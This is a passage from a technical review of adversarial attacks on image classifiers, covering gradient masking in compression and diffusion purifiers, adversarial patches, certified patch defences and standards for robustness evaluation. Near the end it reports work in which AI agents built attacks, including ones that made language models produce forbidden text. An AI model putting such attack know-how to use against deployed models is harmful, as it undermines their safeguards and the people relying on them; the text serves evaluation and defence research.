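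Räber and colleagues point out that accuracy approaches zero at 16/255, which would be unlikely if the gradients were useless. This is a reasonable argument against complete masking, since Hyperprior, whose gradients are useless to an attacker, was still 77.84% accurate under the same 400-step attack at that budget. But partly masked gradients could be good enough to find an adversarial image within a large budget and still miss one within a small one.

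They also measured how rough the loss is around attacked images, since a rough surface makes gradients less reliable. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.054 for the classifier alone, 0.334 with CRDR at low realism and 0.316 at high realism. Raising the realism did not make the surface rougher, so the two settings can be compared fairly. But both surfaces were about six times as rough as the classifier's own, so an attacker may have trouble attacking either.

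There is a further hint of this trouble in one of their adaptive attacks, where the attacker calculates gradients through CRDR at one level of realism while the defender uses another. Against the low-realism version at 8/255, gradients from the matching setting worked best, as expected. Against the high-realism version, gradients from a much lower setting reduced accuracy to 21.18%, compared with 24.32% for the matching setting. The difference is small, but it suggests that the realistic codec's true gradients are not the best guide to attacking it. These figures come from ten-step attacks. Combining the lower setting with 400 steps might reduce the accuracy at 4/255 below 19.22%.

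Repeated compression is a clearer case of misleading gradients. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that compressing an image many times improved robustness. With 50 rounds of JPEG, a classifier was 67.92% accurate at 8/255 when the attacker differentiated through all 50 rounds, but only 7.10% accurate when the attacker differentiated through one. Lee and Kim similarly succeeded with a shortened diffusion process. The best attack on repeated CRDR also used fewer rounds than the defence, and Räber and colleagues acknowledge that some gradient masking remains.

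### Comparing codecs with diffusion models

Räber and colleagues found CRDR roughly as robust as diffusion purifiers against perturbations of 4/255. They list robust accuracies of 35.88% for CRDR under ten steps of PGD, 38.71% for DiffPure and 42.15% for Lee and Kim's improved version. However, the attacks were not equally strong, because the two diffusion figures come from Lee and Kim, who used 20 steps and averaged over 20 random draws at each step.

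The tests are better matched at 50 steps, where CRDR kept 23.30% accuracy and DiffPure kept 22% in Du and colleagues' test with exact gradients. Both tests used a ResNet-50 and a budget of 4/255, but they used different images, and DiffPure's sample was small. The two defences therefore appear about equally robust at this budget, but DiffPure was more accurate on clean images (77% against 62%).

Räber and colleagues also directly attacked a weakened version of Lee and Kim's improved purifier, with only nine diffusion steps. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, 100 steps of PGD left about 20% accuracy, after allowing for errors on clean images. They call this only slightly higher than CRDR, but CRDR kept 8.86% with the same limit and number of steps. The diffusion test started from only 64 images because each graphics processor could attack about 16 a day. The study also left out diffusion-based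 codecs, the most realistic ones, because of the compute required. Wang and colleagues later tested how attacks transfer between purifiers, and included JPEG but no learned codec.

### Adversarially trained classifiers at the same budget

The table compares adversarial training with purification on ImageNet at 4/255, using figures from Lee and Kim, Du and colleagues, and Räber and colleagues.

| Defence | Attack | No attack | Under attack |
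|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | PGD, 20 steps | 63.9% | 39.1% |
| DiffPure with an ordinary ResNet-50 | PGD, 20 steps, shortened process | 71.5% | 38.7% |
| DiffPure with an ordinary ResNet-50 | PGD, 50 steps, exact gradients | 77.0% | 22.0% |
| CRDR at high realism with an ordinary ResNet-50 | PGD, 400 steps | 62.0% | 19.2% |
| Adversarially trained Swin-L | PGD, 10 steps | 79.4% | 62.3% |

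Among the ResNet-50 rows, adversarial training and DiffPure look equally robust under the 20-step attack. A stronger attack sharply lowers DiffPure's accuracy, but the adversarially trained network shows little sign of the same weakness. Nie and colleagues report 37.89% accuracy for essentially the same network under AutoAttack, only about a point lower than under the 20-step attack.

The last row shows how much newer classifiers have improved. Swin-L is a large vision transformer, so its lead over the ResNet-50 reflects its size and design as well as its training. It is one of 11 models that Räber and colleagues took from the top of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. At 4/255, these models had accuracies between 58.00% and 70.66%. Stronger attacks would probably lower these figures somewhat, particularly the highest, which belongs to a mixture of classifiers. But even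 the lowest is about three times the accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-50 defended by CRDR after 400 steps.

Räber and colleagues combined the two approaches by placing CRDR in front of all 11 robust models. A purifier that removes adversarial noise should help any classifier, but every model became less accurate. The models lost between 1.4 and 2.7 percentage points on clean images and between 3.9 and 6.0 under attack at 4/255. Damage to ordinary image content alone might be expected to cause similar losses in both cases, but the attack caused more errors with the codec than without it.

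Räber and colleagues offer two untested explanations. The codec may discard features that the robust models rely on, or those models may have overfitted to clean and PGD-perturbed ImageNet images. Another possibility is that a robust classifier is already insensitive to much of the fine detail that the codec replaces. Perturbations that still fool it would then have to alter larger structures, which the codec is meant to preserve.

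Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure made an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier more robust, but they tested it with an attack that computed gradients with the adjoint method. Under Lee and Kim's stronger attack at 8/255, one such classifier was 69.03% accurate alone and 58.24% accurate behind a diffusion purifier. With more purification noise, accuracy fell to 52.97%.

DiffPure can be used without knowing the attack budget in advance, an advantage of purification that a comparison at a single budget does not show. Adversarial training prepares a classifier for a particular kind of perturbation, and the resulting robustness may not carry over to others. Nie and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against ℓ∞ attacks that kept 49.0% accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 but only 19.2% under an ℓ2 budget of 1. Du and colleagues' exact-gradient attack, with an ℓ2 budget of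 0.5, left DiffPure 77.65% accurate on CIFAR-10. However, a perturbation of that length spread evenly over the image changes each value by only about 2.3 levels, so this attack is considerably smaller than one that changes every value by 8.

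## Attacks that are localised but large, or not small at all

Nearly all the attacks discussed so far make small changes across the whole image. An adversarial patch instead makes changes of any size within one small region. An attacker can print a patch and stick it on a road sign, but cannot easily add noise to everything else in the camera's view. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni et al., 2020) therefore considers patches the more practical threat to real-world vision systems.

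Brown and others introduced the adversarial patch in 2017. They optimised one pattern over many photographs, positions and viewing angles so that it would work almost anywhere in a scene. The patch has to cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time. LaVAN (Localized and Visible Adversarial Noise), which followed in 2018, can succeed by covering about 2% of the image, because the attacker designs the noise for one image and one position. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) reports that shifting the noise even slightly makes it ineffective.

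A patch that covers 2% of an image can still be a large perturbation. If a 42-by-42 patch in a 299-by-299 image changes each value inside it by half the brightness range, the perturbation's ℓ2 length is about 36. Changing every value in the whole image by 8/255 gives a length of about 16.

### Finding a patch by its texture

Naseer and colleagues noticed that these patches contain sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, concentrated in one area. Their defence, Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS), looks for such areas and darkens them. Here "gradient" means the difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels, not the gradient of the classifier's loss.

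The defender calculates the size of this difference at each pixel and rescales the results to run from 0 to 1. The defender then divides this map into overlapping 15-by-15 blocks and sets every block with an average of 0.1 or less to zero. If ḡ(x) is the resulting map, the classifier receives

T(x) = x ⊙ (1 − λ · ḡ(x))

where the defender clips λ · ḡ(x) to at most 1. With λ = 2.3, a pixel with a map value of 0.2 keeps 54% of its brightness, and any pixel above about 0.43 turns black. Smooth areas do not change at all.

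Naseer and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 with LaVAN on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, placing the patches near the border. The attacker did not account for the preprocessing. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Preprocessing | No attack | Patch covering 2% | Patch covering 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 11.0 | 0.8 |
| Rounding to 3 bits | 72.8 | 13.4 | 1.3 |
| Total variance minimisation | 70.2 | 14.5 | 1.7 |
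| JPEG, quality 80 | 74.4 | 18.1 | 2.1 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.5 | 52.8 | 37.2 |
| Median filter | 70.6 | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| LGS | 71.1 | 70.9 | 69.4 |

Guo and colleagues justified total variance minimisation by saying that adversarial noise tends to be "small and localized", but the method does almost nothing against noise confined to one place. Smoothing can flatten a change of a few levels, but it leaves a strong pattern largely intact. Naseer and colleagues took the method from a standard image library, so it may have differed from Guo and colleagues' version, which first drops half of the values at random. The argument for smoothing therefore depends on the noise being small, not just localised.

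LGS uses the opposite property, since it works best when the noise is strong enough to stand out. But it also relies on a prediction that attackers will make sharp changes between pixels. The threat model limits the area of the patch but does not require such changes.

Naseer and colleagues tested an adaptive attack, BPDA, on 1,000 images with a 2% patch. It succeeded 18% of the time against LGS, compared with 73% against JPEG and 78% against total variance minimisation. They concluded that LGS was by far the most resistant of the defences.

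Chiang and colleagues then attacked LGS by calculating gradients through the smoothing formula. The steps that select blocks have no useful gradient, but the multiplication by 1 − λ · ḡ(x) provided enough gradient information for the attack. They also attacked digital watermarking, an earlier defence that finds and masks regions that strongly influence the classifier's loss. BPDA with the identity was enough for that attack.

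| Defence | Attacker | 42-by-42 patch | 52-by-52 patch | 60-by-60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | oblivious | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| LGS | calculates gradients through LGS | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking | oblivious | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital watermarking | BPDA | 13% | 8% | 5% |

The choice of substitute probably explains much of the difference between the two adaptive tests of LGS. Attackers using BPDA usually assume that the preprocessor returns something close to its input, but LGS can turn a patch black. An attacker who uses the gradients of the LGS formula itself can see that adding contrast darkens the patch, and can look for a smoother pattern. Naseer and colleagues also used a targeted attack, while Chiang and colleagues used an untargeted one.

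Even Chiang and colleagues' attacker could place patches only in the corners of the image. *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2022) optimised a patch's pattern and position together to attack face-recognition systems. The attacker made patterns using substitute networks, then used the target's scores to adjust the position, the step size and the weight given to each substitute. The best result was a 96.65% success rate, with an average of 11 queries.

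They also found that position and content depend on each other. A pattern made for one part of the face usually worked only near that spot, and it tended to resemble the features there, such as an eyebrow with a slightly different shape. An attacker who fixes the position before optimising the pattern will therefore miss many good combinations. Patterns that resemble facial features may be harder to recognise as foreign than the noisy squares LGS was designed to find, although that would need a direct test.

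### Proofs based on the size of a patch

A defender can assume only the size of a patch and try to prove that no patch of that size, whatever its content or position, can change the answer for a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images with both a correct answer and such a proof. It is a lower bound on accuracy under the best possible attack, whereas robust accuracy is an upper bound.

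Chiang and colleagues produced the first proofs of this kind for patches. They let every value inside the patch range from black to full brightness and calculated how much each layer's outputs could change. On CIFAR-10, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image, the method certified 30.8% of the images, but accuracy without an attack was only 47.8%. The method required too much computation for ImageNet.

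#### PatchGuard

*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) limits how much of the network a patch can affect. An image classifier calculates many local features, each from one region of the image called its receptive field. In a ResNet-50, this region measures 483 by 483 pixels, larger than a whole ImageNet photograph, so a small patch can influence most features. PatchGuard uses networks with small receptive fields, such as BagNet-17, where each feature depends on only 17 by 17 pixels.

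If a patch is p pixels wide, each receptive field is r pixels wide and neighbouring fields are s pixels apart, the patch can affect a square of features at most

w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features wide. For a 32-pixel patch and BagNet-17, where s is 8, w is 6. The patch can then corrupt 36 of the 676 local features, or about 5%.

Each local feature provides some evidence for every class, and an ordinary network adds it all up. An attacker who controls 5% of the features can cause a misclassification by creating very large evidence for the wrong class. PatchGuard first sets negative evidence to zero, so the attacker cannot subtract from the right class without limit. For each class, it then finds the w-by-w window with the most evidence, removes it, and adds up the rest.

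The proof relies on PatchGuard always removing the window with the most evidence. Suppose the evidence for a wrong class is t outside the corrupted window and e inside it. The removed window has evidence of at least e, because the corrupted window was also a candidate. The remaining evidence is at most t + e − e = t, so the attacker gains nothing by increasing e.

An attacker can at most reduce the right class's evidence in the corrupted window to zero. PatchGuard then removes the strongest remaining window. Suppose a photograph of a dog has 100 units of evidence for "dog", with 15 in the corrupted window and 20 in the strongest remaining one. At least 65 units remain. If "cat" has 30 units outside the corrupted window, it cannot end up with more than 30, however much the attacker adds inside the window. The defender repeats this check for every window and every wrong class, using only the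 clean image.

This guarantee comes with much lower accuracy on ordinary images. BagNet-17 classifies 56.5% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly without any defence, compared with 76.1% for a ResNet-50. PatchGuard lowers BagNet-17's accuracy by another three points at most.

#### Masking the image

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) removed the need for a special network by masking the image instead of the features. The defender prepares a set of masks so that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask hides it completely. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, 36 overlapping masks of 64 by 64 pixels are enough.

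One masked image is then free of the patch, but the defender does not know which one, and the attacker may control the predictions on the others. If all 36 predictions agree, PatchCleanser returns that label. If not, it runs a second round, adding every mask in turn to each masked image whose prediction differs from the majority. It returns a minority label if adding the second mask never changes that prediction. If no minority label passes, it returns the majority label.

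The proof requires the classifier to be right on the clean image under every pair of masks. Given that, each way of returning a wrong label leads to a contradiction:

- A unanimous first round cannot be wrong, because one mask hides the patch and gives the right label.
- A wrong minority label cannot pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and brings back the right label.
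- A wrong majority label cannot be returned, because the mask that hides the patch would give the right label as a minority prediction, and that label would pass the second round.

PatchCleanser, using a vision transformer, certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image, and its accuracy on clean images was within one percentage point of the undefended network's.

A defender who only needs a warning can use one round of masking and raise an alarm if any mask changes the prediction, as in the detection schemes that *MRCert* (2026) describes. Detection is easier to certify, and reached 74.3% on ImageNet in Xiang and colleagues' comparison. But an attacker can trigger the alarm at will, which is a problem for a driverless car with nobody to take over.

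#### CertMask

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to get a guarantee from a single round of masking. They assumed a rectangular patch of known size and arranged the masks so that k of them each hide it completely, wherever it is. A mask of width M completely hides a patch of width 2r only if the patch's centre lies in the middle M − 2r pixels of the mask. Covering every position therefore means tiling the image with these central areas. With 48-pixel masks and a 32-pixel patch, they are 16 pixels wide.

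If the masked images give different predictions, CertMask returns a class that received exactly k votes, or the majority class if there is none. The table compares the certified accuracy, in per cent, that each paper reports on ImageNet.

| Defence | Clean accuracy (2% setting) | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard, BagNet-17 | 54.6 | 32.3 | 26.0 | 19.7 |
| PatchCleanser, vision transformer | 83.9 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
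| CertMask, vision transformer | 84.5 | 77.6 | 75.5 | 74.0 |

CertMask's figures look much better, but its theorems prove only that the masks cover every patch position, not that the vote returns the right label. For example, by the paper's formula, the main setting with k = 6 needs 1,176 masks for a 2% patch. Suppose the classifier outputs the right label, "dog", for the six masks that hide the patch and for one more that leaves a thin strip of it visible, but outputs "cat" for the other 1,169. "Dog" then has seven votes, so no class has exactly six, and CertMask returns "cat".

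This is probably common, because neighbouring masks are only five to eight pixels apart and several will only just fail to cover the patch. The defence can therefore be wrong under attack even if the classifier is right under every mask on the clean image. PatchCleanser uses its second round to prevent this. Until CertMask's voting rule is proved correct or replaced, its certified accuracy should not be treated as a lower bound.

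The efficiency claim also needs qualification. CertMask's computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number. But PatchCleanser uses 36 masks, so it usually needs 36 predictions for a clean image and at most 666 for any image, compared with 1,176 for CertMask.

#### When the mask hides the object

PatchCleanser's proof is sound, but it may certify very few images if the classifier depends on a small detail. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested it on German traffic signs with a 2.4% patch. With normally trained networks, it certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of 2,000 images. With the smaller of the two networks, it certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs, because one mask can hide the digits, which makes the signs for 30, 50 and 80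 look the same.

Saxena and colleagues retrained the networks on signs covered by pairs of the same masks, which raised certified accuracy to between 53.5% and 60.0%. The better network was 85.7% accurate against patches made for the undefended classifier. Its accuracy against the best possible patch therefore lies between 60.0% and 85.7%.

### What the guarantees leave out

These proofs cover only the patches the defender planned for. With PatchCleanser's 64-pixel masks, a patch 33 pixels wide instead of 32 can be placed so that every mask leaves at least one row or column of it uncovered. One visible row or column may not be enough to fool the classifier, but the proof no longer rules out that it could.

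The defender can plan for larger patches, but fewer images can then be certified. PatchCleanser certified 46.1% of ImageNet images against a 64-by-64 patch and 20.5% against a 112-by-112 patch, which covers a quarter of the image. Overestimating the patch size hardly affects accuracy on clean images and lowers certified accuracy only gradually.

Two patches in different places also defeat the basic proofs. PatchGuard removes one window per class, and there may be no single PatchCleanser mask that hides both patches. Xiang and colleagues extended PatchCleanser by using pairs of masks in each round, so the classifier has to be right under four masks at once. The extension certified 45.8% of 500 ImageNet images against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against one patch of 2%. Allowing any rectangle that covers up to 1% of the image, including long, thin ones, reduced certified accuracy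 from 68.2% to 49.8%.

None of these guarantees cover noise across the whole image. A 64-by-64 mask covers about 8% of a 224-by-224 photograph, so about 92% of the noise remains wherever the defender places the mask. In PatchGuard, the noise reaches every local feature. A defence that is provably safe against a bright sticker can therefore have no guarantee against noise that changes each pixel by one brightness level.

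### Changes that are not small

Some changes are neither small nor localised. Chiang and colleagues list rotation and translation among the attacks that can alter every pixel, citing a 2017 paper by Engstrom and others. Rotating a 224-pixel photograph by 5 degrees moves the pixels at the middle of each side by about 10 pixels. A person hardly notices this, but if the photograph shows a black object against a white wall, some values along the object's outline change by 255 levels, 32 times the usual norm budget of 8.

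Rotating or shifting an image adds no noise for preprocessing to remove. A slightly tilted photograph compresses normally, and a diffusion model is unlikely to straighten it. The attacker also does not need gradients, because trying 31 angles with 25 shifts each takes only 775 queries.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) argues that real attackers are seldom confined to changes people cannot see. The changes an attacker can make depend on their goal. Someone who uploads a pirated film can crop it or alter its colours, as long as people will still watch it. Someone trying to unlock a stolen phone can show the camera anything. Even in the usual example of a car that misreads a stop sign, the attacker does not need subtle noise because they can knock the sign over.

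If attackers can submit any picture, their simplest attack is to try ordinary ones until the classifier makes a mistake. Preprocessing can make this attack easier by damaging ordinary images. Räber and colleagues' realistic codec lowered accuracy on clean images from about 80% to 62%, which would reduce the average number of attempts needed from about five to fewer than three.

Carlini and colleagues defend small budgets as a minimum requirement, and an attacker who may make any change can also make a small one. This reasoning holds for people who submit image files, such as a seller uploading a product photograph to a web shop. It is weaker for someone with a sticker, who cannot choose the value of every pixel the camera records. PatchCleanser could fail completely against faint noise across the image and still stop every patch on the 62.1% of images it certifies. For physical attacks, a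 patch of a stated size is therefore a better test than a small norm budget, which is not strictly necessary.

This excuse is weaker for JPEG compression and total variance minimisation. The justification for both is that the noise is small, so a small budget tests them under the conditions they were meant for.

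## What a robustness evaluation should require

A small budget is a fair test of JPEG compression, but a weak attack within that budget can make almost any preprocessor look robust. In 2017 hardly any designers of defences tried an adaptive attack on their own work, and by 2020 nearly all did. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Most of the designers had run an adaptive attack, though at least three had not. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of all thirteen well below the published figures, using only well-known techniques. Asking designers to run an adaptive attack is therefore not enough, because they can run it badly.

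### Fixing the claim first

A defence's designers should fix the threat model before testing, specifying the perturbation budget, the attacker's goal and what the attacker knows. Athalye and colleagues think the attacker should at least know the network's architecture and training algorithm and be able to send queries. Fixing the threat model in advance stops designers from responding to a successful attack by declaring another part of the system secret.

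Attacks must also stay within the threat model. Zhang and colleagues' first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere accidentally exceeded the limit of 8 levels. Measuring the distance between each finished adversarial image and its original catches this kind of error.

An evaluation should label results against an oblivious attacker as such. One of the thirteen defences, the robust sparse Fourier transform, compresses an image by keeping only its strongest DCT coefficients. Its designers claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST against an attacker who could change 55 pixels, but they had attacked only the classifier. The claim was implausible because earlier research had found that changing 25 pixels can change which digit people see. When Tramèr and colleagues ran a standard attack through the compression, it had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network.

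Tramèr and colleagues recommend moving results against oblivious attackers, who don't know about the defence, to an appendix, where they serve as a check that the defence does anything. That suits a paper that claims robustness to informed attackers. A paper that claims only to stop oblivious attackers can put these results first, provided it explains why attackers will stay unaware of the defence.

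### Attacking the whole pipeline

The attacker's gradients should account for every part of the defence, including its randomness. Two of the thirteen defences, Mixup Inference and ME-Net, randomly alter each image before classifying it, and their designers had tried an adaptive attack on each.

Mixup Inference blends each incoming image with randomly chosen pictures, one per blend, and averages the class scores over 15 blends. Each blend is 60% input and 40% other picture. Blending shrinks a change of 8 levels to 4.8, and the designers expected the other picture to disrupt what remained. They put the defence in front of an adversarially trained network that was 42.5% accurate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They reported that, with blending, the network was 63.4% accurate against an oblivious attacker and about 57% accurate against an adaptive one.

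These two figures made Tramèr and colleagues suspicious, because an attacker who knows the defence should do much better than one who does not. The gap was small because the designers' code made several perturbations for the same image, none of them very effective, and averaged the finished perturbations. If half of them raise a pixel by 8 levels and half lower it by 8, the average leaves that pixel unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead calculated gradients through the blending at each of 50 steps. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, so blending had added only about one percentage point to the network's own robustness.

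ME-Net is closer to total variance minimisation. It drops a large share of the pixels at random and fills them in by assuming that the image, treated as a matrix of numbers, has a simple overall structure. Its designers attacked it using BPDA with the identity and restarted the attack from several random points. But they computed each gradient from a single random choice of dropped pixels, which makes the gradient noisy, and restarting the attack does not reduce that noise.

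That attack reduced ME-Net's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 35% at 8/255. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 random choices at each step (EOT), accuracy fell to 15%. Accuracy for a version of ME-Net with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, whereas the same kind of network exceeds 40% with adversarial training alone.

When ME-Net's classifier was attacked without the preprocessor, its accuracy never fell below 10%. Much of the 15% accuracy that remained under attack with the preprocessor therefore probably came from training the network on damaged images rather than from rebuilding the input at test time. Any test of a preprocessor should include this comparison, or evaluators may credit the preprocessor with the classifier's robustness.

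Designers also often test a new defence by reusing an attack that broke an earlier one. Räber and colleagues criticise Lee and Kim, who broke DiffPure, for testing their own improved purifier only with the same attack.

### Diagnosing a failed attack

If an attack on the whole pipeline fails, either the preprocessor removes the noise or the attacker's gradients are poor. Räber and colleagues show how to tell which in their tests of Hyperprior, the learned codec whose gradients had already proved misleading at 8/255. At 4/255, PGD with the codec's own gradients did not reduce the accuracy of a ResNet-50 behind Hyperprior, which was 78.84% under attack and 78.73% on clean images.

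An oblivious attack reduced accuracy to 48.76%, so the codec does not remove all noise of this size. This result also makes the 78.84% meaningless as a measure of robustness, since an attacker who knows more can always ignore the extra knowledge and run the same attack.

Räber and colleagues replaced the codec's gradients with random numbers. After 400 steps on 5,000 images, accuracy was 79.22% with random gradients and 78.92% with the real ones. At 16/255, the random gradients lowered accuracy slightly more (to 76.58%, against 77.84% with the real ones). The codec's gradients were therefore practically useless to the attacker.

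The remedy was to use BPDA with a better substitute for the codec. BPDA reduced accuracy at 4/255 to 10.94% with the identity function as the substitute, and to 0.98% with a U-Net trained to imitate the codec.

A learned substitute is not always the best choice. The table shows the percentage accuracy for four codecs under a ten-step attack at 4/255. For JPEG, "own gradients" means the gradients of a smooth version of the codec.

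| Codec | Oblivious attack | Own gradients | Identity | Learned substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 48.76 | 78.84 | 10.94 | 0.98 |
| JPEG | 65.68 | 8.72 | 18.70 | 5.19 |
| HiFiC | 59.52 | 11.83 | 44.65 | 24.04 |
| CRDR, high realism | 59.80 | 35.88 | 56.36 | 47.62 |

An evaluation should try the identity, a learned substitute and, where they exist, the preprocessor's own gradients, because the best choice varies by codec. The learned substitute worked best against Hyperprior and JPEG, while the codec's own gradients worked best against the two realistic codecs. A researcher who used only the identity would have reported 44.65% accuracy for HiFiC, nearly four times its accuracy under the best attack.

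### Five signs of masked gradients

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest an attack is failing because of poor gradients:

- **A single step does more damage than many steps.** An attack that can correct its course should do at least as well as one that cannot.
- **A less informed attack does better.** The designers of thermometer encoding measured 80% accuracy under their own white-box attack on the adversarially trained version. Adversarial examples made on a different network reduced it to 67%.
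- **An attack with no limit on its changes sometimes fails.** Such an attacker could replace the whole image.
- **Random search succeeds where gradients fail.** Trying 100,000 or more random changes within the budget should not turn up adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed.
- **A larger budget hardly helps.** Hyperprior's accuracy under 400 steps of PGD was 79.06% at 2/255 and still 77.84% at 16/255.

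Raising the budget until accuracy reaches zero checks for several of these problems at once. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget of ε = 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. A fixed classifier must then give every picture the same label, so its accuracy can be at most 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. A paper proposing a defence based on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% at that budget. It cited the falling accuracy curve as evidence that the gradients were sound, but the curve should have fallen much further. Tramèr and colleagues found that a numerically unstable calculation was corrupting the gradients. Their attack used a stable calculation and several attempts per image, and it reduced accuracy at ε = 0.031 from the reported 57% to under 5%.

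Passing all five checks does not prove that a defence is robust, because each check compares only attacks that the researcher has run, and all of those attacks may be weak. Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case.

The energy-based purifier that Du and colleagues broke with exact gradients is a good example. *Stochastic Security* (Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, 2020), which introduced the purifier, reported 78.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under an attack on the classifier alone and 54.9% under BPDA with EOT. The better-informed attack did more damage, as it should, and Hill and colleagues called it the strongest known attack on preprocessing. Yet the exact-gradient attack, which Hill helped to develop, left a retrained version with 6.08% accuracy.

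An attack with good gradients can still fail if it optimises the wrong objective. Another of the thirteen defences trains a separate detector for each class and rejects an image unless the detector for the predicted class is confident. Its designers' attack raised the score of whichever wrong detector was highest, even if it was not the detector for the predicted class. Tramèr and colleagues at first thought the defence would hold. They then targeted one wrong class at a time and raised only that class's detector score, which cut accuracy from 30% to 11%.

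### More steps, more attempts and different attacks

A researcher should keep increasing the number of attack steps, and the number of random draws per step, until accuracy stops falling. Räber and colleagues' results for CRDR show how misleading ten steps can be. But stable accuracy may only mean that one kind of attack can't lower it further, as Tramèr and colleagues found with an ensemble of networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01.

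| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As published, with 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| More attempts with that attack | 0% |

Running more than 250 steps made no difference, so a researcher who stopped there would have reported 10%. The attack that eventually succeeded starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original, as the Boundary Attack does.

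This ensemble's designers had run many attacks, but several were closely related to PGD and likely to fail together. A large difference between the results of two similar attacks also needs explaining. In another of the thirteen papers, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with one loss and over 32% with another. Tramèr and colleagues traced the gap to code that left out the sign in the PGD update.

Transfer and query attacks are useful because they do not need gradients through the defence. However, typical transfer attacks succeed less than half the time, so Tramèr and colleagues warn that they usually cannot disprove a claimed accuracy below about 50%. The designers of k-Winners-Take-All, a network whose output jumps at the slightest change to the input, tested it mainly with transfer attacks. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 randomly altered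 copies and used it to attack the network, which reduced accuracy from 13.1% to 0%. The accuracy of an adversarially trained version fell from 50.0% to 0.16%.

Query attacks have the opposite weakness, since randomness in a defence makes them less reliable. The ME-Net paper reported that its defence withstood two query attacks, but this is weak evidence that it would withstand an attacker who averages over the randomness.

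The final accuracy figure should count an image as misclassified if any of the attacks fools the model. Räber and colleagues' summary table instead gives each codec's accuracy under its most effective attack. If another attack succeeded on some of the remaining images, the combined accuracy would be lower.

### When an attack on a random defence succeeds

An evaluation of a random preprocessor must define what counts as a successful attack, because the label for the same image can change from run to run. Tramèr and colleagues tested a random classifier that had a 5–10% chance of misclassifying an ordinary test image on any given run. At 5%, someone who submits the same clean image ten times has a 40% chance of seeing at least one error. If a single error counts as success, an attacker can succeed without perturbing the image.

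Athalye and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring the model to be wrong in all ten runs. This rule is so strict that an image that fools the model on 90% of runs meets it only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). A 100% attack success rate under this rule is therefore strong evidence against a defence, but a lower rate understates the damage.

Hill and colleagues propose judging the average prediction instead, which the defender estimates by averaging the class scores over many runs. The attack succeeds only if this average prediction is wrong. Some images changed label from one average of about 10 runs to the next, but were consistently classified correctly when about 150 runs were averaged.

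The number of runs can change the result in either direction, because averaging strengthens whichever label is already ahead. Du and colleagues measured DiffPure's accuracy under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5 at 70.00% with one run per image and 77.65% with 50. For another diffusion purifier under an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255, accuracy fell from 41.56% to 35.48%. Single runs also make small tests unreliable. In three trials on the same 60 images, DiffPure's accuracy ranged from 48% to 58% with one run and from 55% to 58% with 50.

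The success rule should match the deployed system. An average over 150 runs describes a defender who purifies each image 150 times. If the deployed system purifies each image once, the evaluation should report its average chance of being right on a single run.

### Whether adaptive attacks can be automated

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. They meant a fixed procedure that a researcher could run on any defence. An AI agent that reads a defence's paper, studies its code and writes an attack specific to it is a different kind of automation.

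*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could produce adversarial images that defeat a defence, given its description and code. The benchmark has 51 defence implementations from real research code and 24 from a self-study course, which rewrites published defences to be as easy to analyse as possible. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course versions but only 13% of the real ones. The best agent on the real defences broke 21% of them and 54% of the course versions.

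Some of these defences already had published attacks, but giving the models the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve their results, so knowing how to break a defence was not the only obstacle. The large gap between their results on real and simplified code suggests that the models struggled with messy research software. The benchmark's designers also warn that breaking one of their implementations does not settle whether the original defence works, because they may have simplified it or chosen poor settings.

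These results are for models from early 2025, and agents have improved since. In *Claudini* (2026), agents invented, tested and refined attack algorithms for language models, and their algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Those attacks made models produce forbidden or attacker-chosen text, so they do not show how well agents would break an image preprocessor. But they are evidence that designing a new attack does not always require a person.

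Tramèr and colleagues' warning still holds for fixed attack packages. Running an agent as well would take little extra effort, and a successful attack is easy to confirm by classifying the images it produces. An agent's failure is much weaker evidence, because the best agent in *AutoAdvExBench* failed on about four-fifths of the real defences, and those are very unlikely to have all been robust.

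### Whether computing cost counts as protection

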